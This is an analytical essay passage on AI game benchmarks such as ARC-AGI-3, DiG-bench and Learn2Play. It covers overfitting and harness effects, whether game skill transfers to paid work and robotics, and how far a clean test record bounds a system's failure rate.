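A system overfits when its developers or its training have adapted it so closely to a test that the score no longer predicts how it will do elsewhere. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper distinguishes two forms:

- Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds a system with knowledge of particular games and then tests it on those same games. The system may have trained on them, or its harness may contain hints about them.
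- Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone prepares a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. The system may have trained on thousands of artificial lookalikes, or its harness may contain strategies for this type of game.

Keeping test games private prevents developers from training a system on those games, but not on similar ones. In Lantern Maze, for example, developers without access to the tested maze could still train a system on a million other mazes with keys and doors.

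To support leaving special harnesses out of the official ranking, the paper reports a test of one that a Duke University team built around three public games. The harness lets the model run Python code to search the record of its own actions. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on another game, BP35.

These two results only partly support the foundation's conclusion that a harness's success on games its makers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't. TR87 is not one of the three games the paper lists as the team's targets, so the harness apparently helped with at least one game its makers had not seen. It is safer to conclude that a harness can greatly improve results in one unfamiliar game without helping in another, so a strong result in one game is weak evidence of how it will do in others.

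ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* contains a more extreme example. The foundation put as much human knowledge as it could into its own entry, the "Human Intelligence Harness", and reported 95.3%. The same board lists several agents their developers describe as general, including one of Rodionov's, with scores of 99% to 100%. All these scores are from public games, and the foundation does not normally verify them. A score in the high nineties on this board can therefore come from knowledge that people wrote into the harness or from a model that learned the games as it played.

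### From below 1% to 100%

The official scores come from the semi-private games. The table combines the launch figures with later ones from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026), report on GPT-6 Astra, and *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
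| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5, high effort | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved, high effort | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

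The list of results does not include the harness used for the latest models. Its GPT-6 figure is the one with preserved reasoning, so the later scores near 100% may also come from a harness that preserves reasoning.

The two headline figures for Astra differ in reasoning effort as well as in harness. ARC Prize also published results that allow a fairer comparison:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
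|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, the second harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It added even more with reasoning switched off, when there should have been little reasoning to preserve, so part of the benefit probably comes from its other feature, compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue from the summary.

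OpenAI had found the same problem in July. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record of play grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

### What a general harness may add

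OpenAI's result raised the question of whether such settings are fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejected harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that are available to all its customers. He conceded that companies are harder to compare when their settings differ, but considered this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

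This rule is sensible because the same model can use retained reasoning and compaction when it writes software. The rule also permits a general tool such as a code interpreter, as long as the report discloses it. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote a route-finder for a maze game and later added programs for fighting and for predicting patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so that run measures the model and its tools together.

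The standard harness is still useful because it tests how well a model does when it loses its reasoning after each move and must decide for itself what to write down.

### What the rise shows

Some of the rise came from better harnesses, but most of OpenAI's progress came from better models. At maximum effort in the foundation's minimal harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points within two months. Preserving Astra's reasoning added another 36 points. The foundation also changed its scoring in April, replacing the second-best human with the median human as its standard and raising the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the combined effect of these changes as marginal.

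Astra's efficiency rules out the simplest alternative explanation, blind trial and error. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By contrast, in a 2025 competition on a preview of the benchmark, the two best systems explored as many actions as they could, and the winner scored only 12.58%.

Astra also could not have read a walkthrough of the semi-private games unless they had leaked. The result is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games and plan with them. The evidence covers games in which the same action always has the same effect, nothing happens while the player thinks, and the end is clear. ARC Prize states that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world and that the result does not establish general intelligence. The same models' performance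 in paid work needs to be measured separately.

The ability is also less widespread than the top scores suggest. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.6% in November. Inkling 2 Small had solved 81.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, where the player sees examples of a rule but cannot experiment.

### Training on similar games

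Outsiders cannot exclude the possibility that companies trained their models on games like these. The 25 public games show the format to anyone who wants to make more. The foundation's paper describes how such preparation could work for the older puzzles:

1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. Developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
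4. They repeat the process until the model has practised on millions of puzzles.

The foundation believes that frontier models became overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. During a test, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those numbers in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. The model had evidently learned about ARC puzzles in training. This does not show how much the knowledge helped it, since a puzzle's solution rarely depends on the names of its colours.

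The foundation also tracks the difference between scores on public and private games, but it is hard to interpret. The foundation describes the public games as easier than the private ones in its paper, but as harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better. Unless it is clear which set is harder, a small gap could mean that a model generalises well or that one set is easier. The comparison also cannot detect training on lookalike games, which would raise scores on both sets.

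A model trained on thousands of similar games would still have to discover each new game's rules, but a high score would show less about how it handles tasks unlike any in its training. Tests in a different format can help, because practice with coloured grids should be less useful for them.

### DiG-bench

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is a text-based test of this kind. Each of its 70 games shows a short string of characters, usually on one line, and the player answers with a single character. The player has to discover the rules and the goal. In one public game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses, and in another, knaves start telling the truth once the knights outnumber them. Many games have a sandbox for experiments, and the scoring does not penalise extra steps within a generous limit. The researchers keep 49 of the games private.

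Of the eight models that played all 70 games, Claude Opus 5 won the most, with 50, and Qwen 3.6 27B won the fewest, with one. Together, all the models won 57 different games.

At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. This shows that the games are solvable, but not what an average person would score. If each of ten people had a 30% chance of beating a game, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%. Some of the players also came from universities and puzzle-solving communities. The comparison with models is uneven too, because it sets the best of a group of people against, in most cases, a single run of each model.

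To find out what made the games difficult, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the rules and goal of each game but no strategy. Its wins rose from 18 to 69. Nearly all the difficulty for this model was in discovering the rules rather than using them. A demonstration in which the harness explains the game would not reveal this weakness.

More elaborate harnesses did not help. On the 20 hardest games, Opus 5 did no better in Prime Agent, a product that had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, than in the basic harness. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained nothing from agentic harnesses. Harnesses had large effects on ARC-AGI-3, but a better harness had less to add here because the basic harness of Battleday and colleagues already preserved each model's reasoning where possible and almost always kept the complete history.

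In another experiment, the same researchers rewrote five of ARC-AGI-3's public games as short strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, completed every level of all five, averaging 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. Some of the original puzzles depend on space, so the rewritten games are not exact copies, and some of Gemini's runs used an agentic harness. Still, the early models probably scored low largely because of the grids and the loss of memory, and not only because they could not discover rules. If so, part of the rise from below 1% to 100% came from removing those obstacles.

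Battleday and colleagues speculate that models can solve so many new games because companies now train them in a vast range of game-like environments. A short new game might then combine features of games the model has already practised. They cannot check this without access to the training data, but it would explain why models succeed on private games even if those games never leaked.

### Learn2Play Bench

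DiG-bench tests whether a model can work out a game in one attempt. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an agent improves over five or ten attempts at the same game. Its 20 text games have hidden rules that often contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not. An agent that relies on what it has read about offices will do badly until it learns from the results of its actions.

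The researchers rescaled each game's points so that 100 is a reference score, in most games the best possible one. For each agent, they averaged the best scores from three independent trials.

| Player | Harness | Peak score | Average over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | – | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
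| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |
| Average person | – | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people outperformed the best agents. However, the top row combines the highest score in each game among 21 to 30 students, so it does not describe any one person. The average student scored 43.6, far below most of the models' scores. Unlike the students, the agents were also allowed to write programs to analyse a game. Overall, the strongest agents learned these games much better than a typical student, but in some games a few students found strategies the agents missed.

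The students changed their approach more often than the agents did. Among the top three students in each game, a third of the attempts that followed a drop in score set a new personal best, compared with 22% for Opus 5 in a set of simpler harnesses. Agents tended to settle for a plan that partly worked. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of a certain type, failed, and wrote itself a rule never to try that type again, although another combination of that type would have worked.

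The harness mattered much more here than in DiG-bench. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 17.3 points when it moved from OpenCode to Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, and Opus 5 gained 7.3 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to companies training their models in their own harnesses. Codex and Claude Code are general tools that weren't built for these games, so the gains are legitimate by Chollet's rule. But because of these gains, a ranking of models in OpenCode doesn't show how the products people use would rank.

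Half of the games change their characters, objects or layouts between attempts while the rule stays the same. This separates learning a rule from remembering which move worked. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the same version repeated, but by only 2.2 when the details changed. Opus 5's improvement per attempt fell much less, from 4.1 points to 3.5.

In one of these games, the player chooses dishes for a king whose tastes are secret, and the menu changes every time. In several attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, ruled out sourness and then temperature as the reason, and went on to test salt.

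## Transfer to other games and to work outside games

A model that wins private games it has never practised has more than skill at one game. But people who cite such a win usually care about work outside games, such as whether the model could do a company's accounting. They may mean that practice at games made the model better at accounting, or only that a good game score is a sign of a capable model, whatever made it capable. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a company could use games to test a model that had never trained on any, and months of training on games could fail to improve a model's accounting at all.

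To test whether practice at games carries over to other work, such as bookkeeping, researchers train one copy of a model on games and another for as long on something else, then compare how well the two copies keep accounts. Testing whether game scores predict scores on other work requires a different experiment. Researchers take many finished models and check whether those that play better also keep better accounts.

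### The ladder of transfer

Transfer means doing well at one task because of skill acquired on another. It is generally harder when the tasks have less in common. The table lists tasks from most to least similar to the original game.

| Step | What changes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New levels | Layout, enemies, starting points | Scores on levels kept out of training, beside the scores on training levels |
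| New games | Rules, goals, controls, appearance | Scores on a game kept out of both the training and the harness, beside those of first-time human players and of the same model before game training |
| Other software | Menus and files replace the game world, and nothing announces a win | Tasks in ordinary programs, before and after game training |
| Robots | Movements are imprecise and damage is real | Trials on a physical machine, beside those of a controller without game training |
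| Office work | The goal is vague, and someone else decides whether the result is good enough | Real jobs, with the results judged against a professional's |

*Odysseus* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on five levels of Super Mario Land. The model was then tested separately from 50 new starting points in those levels, from 50 more in five levels it had never practised, and on all 32 levels of another game, Super Mario Bros. The paper reports clear signs of transfer to the new levels and to the new game. The two games share a hero and much of their running and jumping, so the new game was only a small change from the first.

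Success on new levels of a game is weak evidence of success in new games. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that another game can change what the actions mean and what the player is trying to achieve. It describes an agent that was tested on two side quests kept out of training. After reinforcement learning, its success rate rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one and from 47.9% to 83.6% on the other. The survey rightly counts this large gain as learning new tasks in a familiar game.

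### Agents trained on many games

Several teams have trained agents that watch the screen and respond with key presses, mouse movements or gamepad buttons, so one agent can play almost any game. *SIMA 2* (2025) presents Google DeepMind's agent, a small Gemini model fine-tuned on games. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes another agent built on a model that handles images and text. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a network on internet videos that show the player's gamepad on screen, which lets software detect the buttons pressed. ByteDance's agent in *Lumine* (2025) learned from a single game, Genshin Impact. In *Lumine 2*, Zou (2026) presents a successor that learned from many games.

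| Agent | Training data | Games kept out of training | Result in those games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 | Seven commercial games and three research worlds | ASKA, Minecraft | More than 10 points above its predecessor in each |
| Game-TARS | About 20,000 hours, over 500 games | Four browser games | Beat human novices in two |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, over 1,000 games | Two games, one at a time | After further training on the game, 10% and 25% better than a network without the earlier training |
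| Lumine | About 1,900 hours of Genshin Impact | Wuthering Waves | 107 minutes for the opening missions (new players: 101) |
| | | Honkai: Star Rail | 7 hours for the first chapter (new players: 4.7) |
| | | Black Myth: Wukong | Could not complete longer tasks |
| Lumine 2 | Over 10,000 hours, 134 games | Honkai: Star Rail, Phantom Blade Zero | Hours of progress |

SIMA 2's performance depended heavily on its game training. In the games it had trained on, it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to experienced players. The Gemini model it started from completed only 3.2% of the tasks in those games, and a larger Gemini model completed 7.0%, even after the researchers had worked on the prompts. *SIMA 2* concludes that training on text and images does not produce skill at acting in such worlds. That conclusion was reasonable for the models of 2025, but Claude Fable 5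 has since finished a Pokémon game from screenshots, though at a much slower pace of play.

In Minecraft, one of the new games, the fine-tuned agent still completed at least some attempts at 26 of 50 kinds of task, while its predecessor had managed two. First-time human players succeeded in about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA, a Viking survival game, and 19% in Minecraft. The researchers say the agent is approaching the level of such players, but they warn against reading too much into the comparison. People mostly failed because they ran out of time, and the agent because it explored badly. People also learned the game within two or three tasks, after which the researchers no longer counted them as newcomers, so the human figures describe someone's first few minutes with a game.

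*Game-TARS* compares the best of at least five runs by its agent with the best score among at least four people, so the comparison doesn't show how the agent or a person would do in a typical round. The browser games also paused while the agent computed its next action. The results do show that the agent could play games it had never practised, and play them well on a good run.

Lumine 2 is the strongest of these agents. It plays in real time from raw pixels, on one consumer graphics card that also runs the game. It finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a game from its training set, in 23.7 hours. It also finished the story of that game's expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not in its training data. An expansion keeps the main game's hero, controls and combat, so this result is closer to playing new levels than to playing a new game. Zou claims that the agent made hours of meaningful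 progress in games that were entirely new to it, which is a weaker result than finishing them. Zou also found that the agent's recurring failures came from memory and from learning during play, and that controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle.

Some claims of transfer still rest on single demonstrations. In *Player-1* (2026), an agent trained on synthetic experience walks through the streets of Watch Dogs 2, a game it had never seen, gets into a car and drives off. The demonstration shows that the agent can string such actions together in a new game, but not how often it succeeds.

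### What carries over from game to game

Magne and colleagues measured which skills carry over. They trained NitroGen on everything except one game, then trained it further on that game. For comparison, they gave an identical network the same further training without the earlier 40,000 hours. They report the relative improvement:

relative improvement = (rate with earlier training − rate without) / rate without

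In a three-dimensional action game, with 30 hours of further training, NitroGen improved on the comparison network by 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks specific to that game. These percentages are relative, so if the comparison network completes 40% of its tasks, a 25% improvement means that NitroGen completes 50%, not 65%. NitroGen had learned how action games usually work but had to learn the rest almost from the beginning. It also can't plan or follow instructions, so these figures concern quick reactions.

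Lumine's mistakes also show these limits. In Wuthering Waves, whose controls and combat resemble Genshin Impact's, it was nearly as fast as new human players, but it called monsters and characters by their Genshin Impact names and sometimes pressed E when the screen asked for F. In Honkai: Star Rail, where characters can't jump, it kept trying to jump across gaps. It also didn't understand that some attacks in the turn-based battles require choosing a target. It got through partly because the game happens to share several keys with Genshin Impact, and it won the last fight after lowering the difficulty. The human times come from only five players with different habits, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, Lumine's results in the three games ranged from near success to failure, and they were worse the less a game resembled Genshin Impact.

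The same pattern may explain two results that seem to conflict. Kaneko (2026), in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, reported on a study in which an AI learned from 1,600 hours of Minecraft and did not become good at other games. Lumine learned from a similar amount of one game and did well in others, but it did best in a close relative of that game. In *GameWAM* (2026), an agent trained on Minecraft played VoxeLibre, a free game that closely resembles Minecraft, without further training. It chopped down a tree in 17 of 20 attempts (85%) and killed a cow in 2 of 20 (10%). The researchers had translated the controls, and they left out tasks involving menus because the two games' menus differ too much.

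Training on more games can also help with a game the agent already knows. Adding data from other games raised Game-TARS's success rate in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, and adding pictures, video and records of agents doing other work raised it to 72%. But the extra data made the training longer. To show that variety caused the improvement, the researchers would have to compare these results with those from training on the same amount of extra Minecraft data.

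### Game training and other abilities

*lmgame-Bench* tested whether practice at a game improves reasoning in general. It trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning for 200 steps on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and on Tetris. The model received a small penalty for each move and a reward for progress. Training on Sokoban also improved the model's performance in Tetris and in Blocksworld, a planning task about stacking blocks.

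In the same experiments, training the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also improved its Tetris. Tetris has little to do with word problems, so part of the gain probably comes from something that any such training teaches, such as working through a problem before answering. Telling the model to write out its thoughts changed its scores considerably even before training. But some of the improvement did come from the games, because models trained on them could still do better than the untrained model, whether or not the untrained model was told to write out its thoughts. This happened in a grid version of Blocksworld, for example. Training on Sokoban and mathematics together improved everything, but less than training on each separately.

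Two other projects from 2025 report transfer to tasks less similar to the training games. In *SPIRAL*, a language model plays simple competitive games against copies of itself, including Kuhn poker, a version of poker with three cards. Training on Kuhn poker alone improved a four-billion-parameter Qwen model by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning. *SPIRAL* attributes this to poker rewarding habits that also help in mathematics, such as splitting a problem into cases and working out expected values. In *Play to Generalize*, a model that can process images practised simple visual games such as Snake, and then did better on geometry and on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures.

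The gains in *SPIRAL* were smaller for a model that had already learned to reason, where they would have mattered more. This model, a Qwen model trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1, improved by only 2.0% on average. *lmgame-Bench* points out that the starting scores *SPIRAL* gives for it on the tests AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are much lower than those DeepSeek published. If a starting score is too low, the improvement is overstated. *lmgame-Bench* is a competing project, but anyone can check the numbers it compares.

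Qwen models pose a further problem for such studies. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that a Qwen model specialised in mathematics gained about 21 points on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with random rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out ability that the model already had. The game studies used different Qwen models, but this result shows why comparing a game-trained model with the untrained one is not enough. The comparison needs a model trained for just as long on something other than a game.

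*Stratagem* (2026) builds on *SPIRAL* and adjusts the rewards to favour reasoning patterns useful beyond one game. Its model beat *SPIRAL*'s in three games that neither had practised, by 0.20 in Snake, 0.20 in a dice game and 0.08 in a game of deception. Training on several games gave the best results on six of nine tests, while training on a single game did better on tests of the skills that game uses. The largest gain from variety was 6.7 points on AIME 2024, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gain of 2.5 points on another competition, AMC 2023, was one more correct answer out of 40. It is plausible that variety helps, but these differences are too small to show how much.

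Game training can also make a model worse at other things. The researchers behind SIMA 2 mixed ordinary text and images into its training to preserve Gemini's abilities, and still measured these changes relative to the original model's scores:

| Test | After imitation of human play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
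| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* calls this a minor regression. That is reasonable for programming, but learning to play noticeably weakened the model in mathematics and science, where its scores fell by 15% to 20%. This result doesn't contradict *SPIRAL*, because SIMA 2 mostly learned to turn pictures into key presses, whereas the *SPIRAL* model practised reasoning in words.

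Learning to turn pictures into movements should be useful to a robot. *D2E* (2025) tests this by training a network first on desktop recordings, mostly of games, and then on robot data. The desktop recordings consisted of 259 hours by human players and more than 1,000 hours of video in which software had inferred the key presses. After both stages of training, the network completed 96.6% of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of jobs for a simulated robot arm, and 83.3% in CANVAS, a navigation test.

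Those rates alone don't show what the games contributed. Other robot models of the time scored well above 90% on LIBERO without any training on games, so the test leaves little room to show a benefit from them. LIBERO also takes place in a simulator, where mistakes do no physical damage. The evidence supports using game recordings as cheap preparation for robot training, but it doesn't show that an agent trained in games could control a robot without further training. SIMA 2 has been tested in settings that look more like the real world. It found its way around photorealistic streets and landscapes generated by another Google model, Genie 3, but it still moved by pressing keys, in a world without weight or friction.

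### Game scores as a prediction

A model's game scores could indicate how well it does other tasks even if practice at games taught it nothing else. General models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, probably because more computation, better data and better training methods improve performance on all of them. If a model wins a game that neither it nor its developers had seen, special preparation for that game can't explain the result. General ability is then a more likely explanation, which is a reason to expect the model to do better at other tasks too. Unseen games are therefore better evidence than famous ones.

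How much more to expect depends on the correlation r between the two scores. Measure each model's distance from the average in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and the best simple prediction is:

expected distance on the other test = r × distance in the game

In the study by Karten and colleagues, Pokémon battle rankings had an average correlation of 0.45 with standard tests, and the highest was 0.77. If these are ordinary correlations, a model one standard deviation above average in battles should be about 0.45 standard deviations above average on a typical test. Battle scores would account for 20% of the variation in test scores at a correlation of 0.45 and 59% at 0.77 (r²). A game score with correlations in this range is useful when nothing else is known about a model, but nearly useless once someone has tested the model on the task itself.

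*lmgame-Bench* reports that individual games align with core abilities. It ranked eight models on six games and on 20 other tests, and found high correlations between the games and tests of mathematics and programming. It then expressed each game ranking as a weighted sum of the rankings on the other tests. Sokoban, Tetris and 2048 were associated with mathematics and programming, the courtroom game Ace Attorney with language, and Super Mario Bros. and Candy Crush with physics. The link between Ace Attorney and language makes sense, since the game consists of dialogue. Candy Crush, which involves matching coloured sweets, has no obvious connection with physics. Eight models are too few to settle such details, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Six games and 20 tests make 120 pairs, and about six of those would reach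 that level by chance if there were no real relation.

Models' rankings can change even between similar games. *SpeedrunBench* had nine models shorten a recorded run of Pokémon Blue up to the first badge. The same nine and two others did this in Tuxemon, an obscure free game of the same kind. Kimi K3 made the largest improvement in Pokémon, 24.4%, but none in Tuxemon. Inkling-Small came last in Pokémon and third in Tuxemon. The researchers suspect that the models' pretraining data contained more about Pokémon. The recordings also differed, which may explain part of the change. The Pokémon run included two lost battles, and most of Kimi K3's improvement came from avoiding one of them. The Tuxemon run followed a route written by a program. *SpeedrunBench* also suggests that skill at speedrunning could transfer to long programming tasks, but didn't test this.

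Completing one long game is an even poorer guide to performance in other games. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red after Opus 4.6 had been stuck for months. But when both models played five small three-dimensional games in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), Opus 4.6 averaged 0.412 and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.328. The whole lead came from one game about finding and approaching a target, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 and Opus 4.7 scored 0.38. Opus 4.7 was very slightly ahead over the other four. The improvements that got it through Victory Road in Pokémon Red apparently gave it no clear advantage in these games.

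### A test against paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures office work more directly than any game does. It uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, which human judges compare with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. A project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure, so an agent that scores 20% may still have done useful work on some of the other 80%.

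In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported both its own and its competitor's scores, so the exact gap should be treated with some caution.

On the private games of ARC-AGI-3, which neither model had seen, Astra scored 99.9% and Fable 97.7%. Yet Fable did acceptable work on projects about twice as often, failing about three in five while Astra failed about four in five. A manager who hired by game score would have rated the two almost equally, with Astra slightly ahead, and could not have told from the scores that both would fail most projects.

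Game scores can fail to predict how well models do other work, partly because a test can't show which of two models is better when both score close to 100%, however much they differ. Harder games might reveal the difference, but work outside games also requires skills that the games don't test. ARC-AGI-3 gives immediate feedback on every action and makes it obvious when a level is complete. An agent making an animation for a client has to open unfamiliar files, keep a character looking the same from scene to scene, notice when the result looks bad, and judge for itself when the work is finished.

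Models have improved at both games and work. In March 2026, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A few months earlier, the best agent had completed 2.5% of the freelance projects. By November, both scores were much higher. This fits the idea that general progress improves both abilities, and it is evidence against the view that models improved only at games. But any two abilities that improve over the same year will appear to be related. To find out whether game scores predict performance at work, researchers would need to compare many models released at about the same time. Fable and Astra show that models with equal game scores can differ greatly at work, but two models are too few to estimate a correlation.

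### Why people are a misleading guide

People often infer general ability from skill at a game, and this has some basis when the player is human. People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet note that chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than the general population.

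There is little good evidence that learning chess makes people more intelligent. Sala and Gobet combined the results of many studies that had taught children chess or music, or trained their working memory, to see whether schoolwork and general mental ability improved. The effects were small to moderate on average, but they were smaller in better-designed studies, especially those in which the comparison group had also taken up a new activity. Attention, novelty and expectation could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of chess. In a later analysis with Tatlidil, *Video Game Training Does Not Enhance Cognitive Ability* (2018), they found small or no effects from video games as well.

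Able people may be more likely to take up chess and persist with it, so skill at a game can predict a person's other skills even though practising the game does little to produce them. The prediction also depends on abilities that human players share. Every chess master has learned to talk, read and deal with other people, so an employer doesn't need to test for these abilities. The small network that finished Pokémon Red had none of them. A general language model has more of them, but in different proportions from people, so correlations measured in people don't show how strongly its game scores predict the quality of its work.

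The research on people doesn't rule out that game training could help a model. A child who spends 30 hours on chess adds a little practice to years of other experience. Developers can give a model more practice than a person could fit into a lifetime, and can choose games for the skills they want to improve. Researchers need experiments on models to find out whether this works, and the chess research shows that those experiments should include a comparison group that practised something else.

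### A method is not a trained player

News reports often describe a different kind of transfer, in which developers use the same method for a game and for a practical task. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 players with a system called Rapid, which runs reinforcement learning on many computers at once. *Learning Dexterity* (2018) describes how OpenAI used the same system to train a robot hand to turn a block to a requested position. A news report could accurately say that the technology behind the Dota players also controls a robot hand.

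OpenAI trained a new network from scratch to control the robot hand, with different inputs, movements and rewards from those of the Dota-playing networks. It practised in a simulator for the equivalent of about 100 years. The engineers kept varying the simulated friction, weights and appearance so that the real hand would be just one more variation. The trained network then worked on a physical hand. This was transfer from simulation to a robot, and it used nothing that the earlier networks had learned about Dota.

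*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also distinguishes between reusing a method and reusing trained weights in research on games. In the long-running General Game Playing competitions, a program receives the rules of a new game and applies its usual search procedure to them. In another project, researchers trained one network on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned it on five others, so the weights carried over only as a starting point for more training.

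Reinforcement learning's success at a game suggests that it could work for another task, provided developers can build a simulator, define a reward and pay for the practice. That is useful to someone training a new system, but a buyer learns very little from it about an existing one. Even systems with a common origin may have different abilities. SIMA 2 began as a Gemini model, but the original Gemini doesn't have SIMA 2's skill at games, and SIMA 2 has lost some of Gemini's ability in mathematics. With Fable 5.2, by contrast, the same model played the unseen games and did the freelance projects.

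## From games to safety-critical work

A client can reject a model's poor work on a freelance project, but a single failure in safety-critical work can kill or injure someone, so a buyer has to know how often the system fails. Evidence that a skill carries over from a game to the job (the subject of the ladder of transfer) is not enough to show this, because a system that can land an aircraft may still crash one time in fifty.

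### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails in a fraction f of its runs, independently each time. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n for large n. If the true rate were higher than the bound, a test of n runs would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

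| Runs, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single published win belongs in the top row. The system may be excellent, but one that fails 19 times out of 20 would also have a 5% chance of winning a single run. Even the bottom row is modest by the standards of safety engineering. A system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 0.1% of them wrong makes about one mistake a day.

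Retries hide failures, as they did for the fifth Lantern Maze team. By the same formula, which *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) also uses, a system with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts (1 − 0.9^15). A player that usually loses can therefore finish a game that lets it try again, as Pokémon Red let Jev. Unattended work often requires every attempt to succeed. A system with a 99% chance of getting through a working day without a serious mistake has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 working days without one (0.99^250).

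All these figures assume that the runs are independent, which they may not be. If a model can't recognise the floor switch it needs to press, fifteen attempts are hardly better than one. Likewise, 3,000 wins in one unchanging maze may provide little more evidence than a single win. The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test, so it doesn't cover fog if every run took place in sunshine.

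### Hundreds of millions of miles

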